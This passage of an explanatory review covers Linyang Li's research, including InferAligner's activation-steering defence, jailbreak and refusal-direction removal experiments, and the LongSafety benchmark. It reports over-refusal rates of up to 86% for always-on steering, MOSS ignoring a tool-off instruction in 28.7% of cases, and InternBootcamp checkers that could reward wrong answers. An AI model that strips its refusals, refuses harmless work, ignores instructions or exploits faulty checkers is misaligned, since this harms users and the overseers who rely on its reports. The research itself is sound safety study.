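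The near-zero rates may not hold elsewhere. The team chose *α* using 40 instructions from the harmful test set, though this probably matters little when almost every attack fails. A bigger concern is that the gate may have learned partly to tell commands from questions, because the harmful samples are mostly commands, such as a request for instructions on stealing someone's identity, while the harmless ones come from TruthfulQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

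A later experiment suggests a similar problem with jailbreaks. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) built a similar detector. It initially flagged 78% of harmless prompts wrapped in jailbreak wording, but none once the training data included such prompts. InferAligner's harmless samples included no such prompts, so its gate could have been reacting to the jailbreak wording as much as to the request inside. If so, it would still stop the attack, but it would also stop a harmless prompt with an unusual preamble.

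### Model families, false alarms and later tests

Wang and colleagues assumed that an aligned model built on the same base as the target exists. InferAligner also worked with Qwen and InternLM models, but each time they took the direction from that family's own chat version. Gan, Li and Luo (2026) point out in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* that adding one model's activations directly to another's requires both models to have the same number of dimensions and a matching arrangement of layers, which in practice limits InferAligner to related models.

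Their own method, CREST, removes the restriction by learning a matrix that translates one model's activations into the other's. With a Llama model as guide, CREST lowered the share of insecure code from a Qwen coding model from 18% to 14% and raised a Mistral mathematics model's score on safety-sensitive questions from 92% to 96%. A medical model that was already safe stayed at 99%. The gains are modest. Gan and colleagues did not test jailbreaks or InferAligner itself, so the study shows that a guide from another family can help, but not that it helps as much as one from the same family.

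Bosco and Srinivasan give stronger evidence that the refusal direction itself can transfer between models. They rotated a refusal direction from Llama into the activation space of Falcon-Mamba, a model with a different internal design, and removed it there. The attack success rate rose from 10.5% to 44.0%, compared with 9.0% when they removed a random direction.

Wang and colleagues suggest a simpler version for developers who have no related aligned model to borrow from. It returns a fixed refusal whenever the gate opens, and they say it works about as well, except that it gives no reason for refusing. This implies that the gate provides most of the protection. Bosco and Srinivasan reached the same conclusion about their own system, which performed only as well as a fixed refusal triggered by the same detector.

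If the gate wrongly flags a harmless prompt, InferAligner shifts it exactly as it would a harmful one, so the model will probably refuse. Wang and colleagues note that a developer who wants an extremely harmless model can raise *b*. In the worked example, raising it from −4.5 to −3 would also open the gate for the prompt at (3, 2). The accuracy figures in the table are unlikely to reveal wrongful refusals, because the team describes those tasks as clearly harmless. Harmless prompts that look dangerous are a fairer test. On one such set, Bosco and Srinivasan's detector wrongly flagged 21%, and the model with the gate refused 46.3%. The fixed refusal did no better, at 47.5%. The detector flagged fewer than half as many prompts as were refused, so many of the refusals must have come from the model itself.

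Steering without a gate makes the model refuse more harmless prompts. On an easier set of these prompts, the same model refused 12% with no defence, 12% with the gate and 86% when the shift was always on. *PatchBench* (2026) also found that an always-on refusal direction noticeably damages answers to harmless prompts. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) used a cruder method as a baseline, starting every answer with the words of a refusal, which raised refusals on one harmless set from 10% to 29%. *AlphaSteer* (2025) instead designs the shift itself so that it barely changes the activations of harmless prompts.

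Other tests have found problems with steering in general. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), earlier experiments found that a steering vector had the opposite of its intended effect on a significant portion of inputs. *SteeringSafety* (2025) found that changing one behaviour often changes others, such as the tendency to flatter users, although reasoning changed by less than 2%. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) shows that steering a model towards an unrelated trait can weaken its refusals. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) found failures that appear only when testers disturb the input. Most of this work concerns steering that is always on, so it does not refute InferAligner, whose gate leaves most prompts unsteered. However, it suggests that the perfect scores of 2024 resulted from easy tests.

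### Harmful requests in long documents

InferAligner's tests used short prompts. *LongSafety* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examines models that process tens of thousands of tokens at once and may encounter a harmful request deep inside a document. Li is the sixth of its fourteen authors. The November 2024 preprint now covers both a test, LongSafetyBench, and a training set, LongSafety.

The team distinguishes three situations: the document is harmless but the question is misleading, an otherwise ordinary document contains a harmful passage, or the whole document is harmful, as when an attacker strings together many examples of a chatbot obeying bad requests. The training set has 17,000 samples averaging 40,900 tokens, each with a safe answer. The abstract of the 2025 version gives the number of training tasks as ten, but the body of the paper gives eight for training and ten for the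 test.

LongSafetyBench has about 1,000 multiple-choice questions. The four options typically stand for misunderstanding the task, missing the relevant passage, noticing the danger but answering unsafely, and noticing it and answering safely. The main score is the share of safe answers:

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.2% | 50.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48.8% | 52.2% |
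| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.4% | 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36.7% | 42.8% |
| InternLM2.5 7B | 40.9% | 47.2% |
| InternLM3 8B | 48.4% | 56.3% |

Every model improved overall, but most still chose an unsafe or mistaken option in more than 40% of cases. In the paper's own results, Llama 3.2 3B fell from 52.5% to 43.5% on partly harmful documents, although the paper says that all the models improved in all three situations. The team also cut the middle out of any test text longer than 32,000 tokens, which may have removed some of the passages that the models were supposed to identify.

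Huang and colleagues argue that safety training on short texts does not carry over to long ones. To test this, they trained two models on the same questions and answers without the long documents, mixed with ordinary long-text data. Llama 3.1 8B reached 50.4% without the documents, compared with 54.5% with them, and Qwen2.5 7B reached 59.1%, compared with 63.7%. Training without the documents produced roughly three-fifths of the improvement that training with them did.

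Picking a safe option from a list is also easier than writing a safe answer, a limitation the team acknowledges. An unrelated benchmark with the same name, *LongSafety* (2025), has models write answers to 1,543 tasks averaging 5,424 words. Most of the 16 models tested gave safe answers less than 55% of the time.

Huang and colleagues checked that training did not harm general ability, but their tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading, like InferAligner's accuracy figures, do not measure how often a model refuses harmless prompts. Results for other safety training suggest that this omission matters. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compared a reasoning model with two versions that other researchers had trained for safety. Both versions refused every harmful request stated outright in a long text, but were less reliable when they had to piece the request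 together from fragments. The original model refused 1.6% of harmless prompts, while the safety-trained versions refused 41.2% and 36.4%.

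## MOSS, the Intern models and training environments

While Li was a doctoral student, Qiu's group built MOSS, a 16-billion-parameter model that was an early Chinese counterpart to ChatGPT. Fudan released it on February 20, 2023, and Li and 23 co-authors published a paper about it in 2024.

### How the team built MOSS

Sun, Zhang and colleagues write in *MOSS* that no Chinese model at the time was strong enough to build on, so the team started from CodeGen, a model for writing code, and continued its pre-training for two months on 128 graphics processors. About 57% of the new training text was English, 28% was computer code and 15% was Chinese. The team hoped that knowledge learned in English would carry over to Chinese. *复旦团队发布MOSS模型，研究成果将开源* (2023), an article in Fudan University's newspaper, describes an early sign that it might. Tianxiang Sun, the main developer, typed a question in Chinese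 into a version trained on text that was less than 0.1% Chinese, and it answered correctly in English.

To turn this model into a chatbot, the team wrote 188 example prompts and used an OpenAI model to generate over a million more, along with full conversations. They put the resulting chatbot online, collected about 100,000 prompts from the public and chose about 10,000 as new examples. From these, GPT-3.5 Turbo generated about 1.1 million conversations, writing both the user's and the assistant's messages. About 75,000 of them dealt with harmlessness and 5,000 with honesty, which here mostly meant that MOSS should give correct facts about itself, such as its name and developer.

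The usual next step was reinforcement learning, in which a chatbot writes answers, a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This requires several models at once and is hard to tune. The MOSS team used a scoring model without reinforcement learning.

First, GPT-4 compared answers that six models of differing quality had given in the same conversations, and the scoring model learned to rate the winners higher. It then scored 100,000 answers from MOSS's existing training data. The team sorted these into six groups and put the group's tag (0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100) in front of each answer. Ordinary fine-tuning on this data trained MOSS to match its answers to the tags. When MOSS is in use, the software always inserts the 100 tag before the answer, so MOSS writes the kind of text that followed that tag in training. In the team's tests, this worked about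 as well as their own attempt at reinforcement learning.

Before the tags were added, MOSS beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on 26.9% of 1,200 prompts from real users, tied on 31.9% and lost on 41.3%. This was a respectable result for a university group, although GPT-3.5 Turbo had generated the conversations used to train MOSS.

### Li's part in MOSS

Li is 18th in the author list, and the paper does not describe each author's contribution. The biography at the end lists Li's interests as training large models and "AI safety studies", but does not connect them to any part of MOSS.

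In March 2023 Fudan University described the team as Qiu and eight students, of whom it named only Sun. It also said that more than 30 students in the laboratory worked on research related to large language models. Three of the paper's 24 authors are professors, so at least 13 of the other 21 were outside the team of eight. The paper may list more people because it also covers later work, such as an April 2023 version that could use a search engine and a calculator.

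Li's role in MOSS is unknown. When explaining their use of AI to generate training data, Sun and colleagues cite a 2023 paper on learning from AI feedback that lists Li as fourth of five authors. Li therefore had relevant experience, but that does not show that Li worked on this part of MOSS.

### The Intern models, and what author lists can prove

Three reports on Shanghai AI Laboratory's models trace Li's move there. *InternLM-Math*, from February 2024, presents open models for mathematics and lists Li third of 22 authors. The InternLM2 report came out a month later. The 2025 report on Intern-S1, a model for scientific work that handles both images and text, lists its authors alphabetically, so Li's place in the list doesn't indicate the size of Li's contribution.

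An author list of this kind shows little more than that Li belonged to the project. The laboratory's smaller papers are more informative because some of them identify a corresponding author, who answers questions about the work and has often led it. Li is one of two corresponding authors on the InternBootcamp report and the only one on the paper about Go. Other people are first authors on both, which fits Li's account of leading a small team.

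### InternBootcamp

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and many questions have no reliable one. InternBootcamp is a library of tasks whose answers a program can score. *InternBootcamp Technical Report* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 1,000 of these tasks, including puzzles, ciphers, algorithm problems and scientific calculations. Peiji Li is the first author, and Linyang Li is 12th of 16.

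Each task is a small program with three parts. One generates a problem at a chosen level of difficulty, another puts it into words, and the third checks the answer. In one task, the model must combine the numbers 8, 43, 65 and 77 to make 28. The checker does not need a stored solution, because it can calculate that an answer such as 77 / (65 − 43) × 8 equals 28. The generator can produce as many problems as training requires.

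The team wrote 118 tasks by hand and had DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, write the rest. At first it tended to make the tasks too simple. In 221 of 228 attempts, its reasoning contained phrases about simplifying the problem. After two more rounds with feedback from running the programs, that number fell to 74.

To catch the remaining faults, the team had another model attempt each task. They discarded tasks on which it scored 85% or more, because these were probably too simple, and tasks on which it scored under 3%, because the checker was probably wrong. This helped, but a manual inspection found that about 19% of the remaining tasks were still wrong and 11% were still too simple. Further filtering left 704 tasks for the main experiments, and the report does not give an error rate for those.

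The first experiment tested whether training on more kinds of task works better. The team trained a model with seven billion parameters on 8, 32, 128 or 512 tasks. For each problem, the model wrote eight answers, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. When all eight were right or all eight were wrong, none scored above the average, so the model learned nothing from that problem. With eight tasks this happened so often that the team stopped that run after 300 steps. With more tasks, training stayed efficient, and final scores rose steadily with the number of tasks. Training on all 512 tasks also enabled the model to learn three tasks that it could not learn when trained on each separately.

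Some of the improvement in scores may come from practice on the kinds of task in the test rather than from better general reasoning. The team removed test problems from the training data but kept tasks of the same kinds, and a random sample of 512 tasks probably includes many more of these than a sample of eight.

The second experiment used the full library to train a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The fine-tuning data consisted of 55,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and a further 11,000 mathematics examples. The scores in the table are percentages.

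| Training | InternBootcamp's own test | Average of nine other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4 | 42.3 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 46.9 | 43.0 |
| Fine-tuning only | 61.1 | 53.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 59.5 | 61.8 |

On InternBootcamp's own test, the two fine-tuned versions beat every open model the team compared them with, the best of which scored 54.5%. But reinforcement learning alone hardly helped on the other tests, where much of the improvement came from imitating DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Two of the nine tests, BBEH and KOR-Bench, had also supplied types of task for the library, although Peiji Li and colleagues treat them as unfamiliar to the model. Nearly half of the final rise from 53.2% to 61.8% came from one science test, on which fine-tuning alone had sharply lowered the score.

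### A language model that plays Go

In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an LLM called LoGos to play Go well and explain its moves in words. Specialised programs have beaten the best human players since 2016 but cannot explain their moves, while general LLMs can talk about Go but play it very badly. The paper, with Linyang Li as second of eight authors, appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

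LoGos receives a game as a list of moves. The team took ten million positions from games by strong players and had KataGo, an open-source Go program, suggest moves for each. They used a fixed template to turn the suggestions into text that compares several moves and picks the best. They then fine-tuned the model on this text, as well as on 100,000 human comments on games and on worked solutions in mathematics and coding. Next, they trained it with reinforcement learning, giving the highest rewards for KataGo's first choice and smaller ones for the rest of its top ten. Models trained with reinforcement learning but without the fine-tuning did not reach even a beginner's level.

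The main test of playing strength uses 1,000 positions and counts a move as correct if it is among KataGo's suggestions. The larger version of LoGos scored 88.6%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general model tested, scored 34.3%, and a program that imitates top amateurs and professionals scored 87.8%.

The test alone cannot support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that LoGos plays at a professional level. Its lead over the imitation program is eight positions, which could be due to chance, and even a program imitating beginners scored 67.4%. LoGos had also trained for this kind of success, since its rewards were based on KataGo's suggestions, whereas the imitation programs learned from human games.

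The team therefore also had programs play each other and computed Elo ratings, which rise after a win and fall after a loss. Under the formula they used, the expected score of player A against player B is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A) / 400))

where *R*_A and *R*_B are the ratings. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%. The correlation between the ratings and the test scores was 0.92, so the test does separate weak players from strong ones. It may still be poor at ranking the strongest, because a wide range of ability makes a high correlation easy to obtain. All the opponents reported were programs, one of them comparable to a mid-level professional. In one game against it, LoGos led for 160 moves and then lost the advantage within 40.

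This collapse seemed to happen because LoGos had to reconstruct each position from the list of moves, which became harder as the game went on. When the team added a grid showing every stone, accuracy stayed high beyond 200 moves.

The explanations were less reliable than the moves. Amateur players judged 226 answers and found 218 of the moves correct. Of the explanations for those 218 moves, 121 were correct, 60 were ambiguous and 37 were wrong. Ma (2025), in slides also titled *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, lists wrong Go terms and ambiguous reasoning among the limitations. The rewards depended on the move and an estimate of the chance of winning, so the reinforcement learning did not penalise a bad explanation for a good move.

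### TL-GRPO and circuit design

The circuit-tuning paper of January 2026 uses InternBootcamp for an engineering problem. The model must choose transistor dimensions for an analogue circuit so that it amplifies enough, works fast enough and uses little enough power. The model proposes a design, receives simulation results and tries again, up to five times.

Each design gets a reward between 0 and 1, the geometric mean of its scores on the separate targets, so complete failure on one target makes the reward 0.

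If three attempts earn 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, the run is worth 0.9, because an engineer will build only the best design. A run that earns 0.6 three times is worth less, although its sum is higher (1.8 rather than 1.5). Training on the sum would favour this second run and teach the model to produce mediocre designs consistently.

GRPO, the method used for LoGos, compares several answers to the same question. Applied to whole runs, it can use the best reward as the score, but it then gives the same credit to every attempt in a run. In the first example, the poor design worth 0.2 would share the credit for the one worth 0.9. TL-GRPO, short for turn-level GRPO, instead stops before each attempt and samples eight alternatives from the same history. The credit for alternative *i* is

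*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

where *r*ᵢ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover the eight alternatives. If the eight second attempts averaged 0.5, the design worth 0.9 would earn positive credit without affecting the credit for the first attempt. Peiji Li and colleagues calculate that this takes no more sampling than comparing eight whole runs.

They trained on eight circuits and held back four. The table below includes Bayesian optimization, a standard statistical method that uses earlier results to choose the next design. The scores are averages of the best design found.

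| Method | Eight trained circuits | Four unseen circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before training | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Bayesian optimization | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, best setting for each group | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| GRPO on whole runs | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| GRPO on single attempts, without history | 0.83 | 0.21 |
| TL-GRPO | 0.97 | 0.35 |

With TL-GRPO, the model nearly mastered the circuits it had trained on, and the comparison with the two other forms of GRPO suggests that scoring attempts separately was the reason. The results on the four unseen circuits are much weaker. These circuits are versions of a similar amplifier for different manufacturing processes, and one of them, with a score of 0.58, accounts for most of the lead over DeepSeek-V3.2. On another, Bayesian optimization scored higher, 0.36 to 0.20, even though it relies on extensive sampling and was at a disadvantage with only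 five simulations allowed.

Peiji Li and colleagues acknowledge that scoring each attempt only by its own reward also has a drawback. A poor design may reveal something that leads to a good one later, but TL-GRPO gives it no credit for that.

In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) study a related limit, the time a model has to finish a task. A model gets few attempts when tools respond slowly, so each must be good, but a small, fast model can make more attempts when tools respond at once. In one text adventure with no delay, a model with eight billion parameters outscored one with 32 billion. With delays of about 50 seconds, the larger model scored higher on all four games tested. The team also trained a model to plan around a deadline, giving no reward for late answers.

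### Whether any of this work measures safety

MOSS is the only one of these systems whose paper reports results on standard safety-related tests. Given sentence openings that tend to draw offensive continuations, it produced the least toxic output of the five models compared. It also did better on TruthfulQA than Alpaca, a chatbot with a stronger base model. Sun and colleagues also tested whether MOSS obeyed an instruction that switched off its tools. It still tried to use the calculator in 28.7% of cases where it should not have. The team treated this as harmless because the surrounding software could ignore the request.

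The InternBootcamp, Go and circuit papers measure only how well models solve problems. When the conference asked about safeguards against misuse, Ma and colleagues answered that their paper on the Go model, LoGos, posed no such risks. That is reasonable for advice on Go moves, but LoGos is also a general LLM, and the team did not test how it responds to harmful requests. It is a fine-tuned base model, much like the specialised models that InferAligner was meant to protect.

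In InternBootcamp, a faulty checker can reward a wrong answer, and some of the automatically written tasks still had faults after the first filter. Peiji Li and colleagues examined the tasks for such errors but did not test whether the trained models had learned to exploit them.
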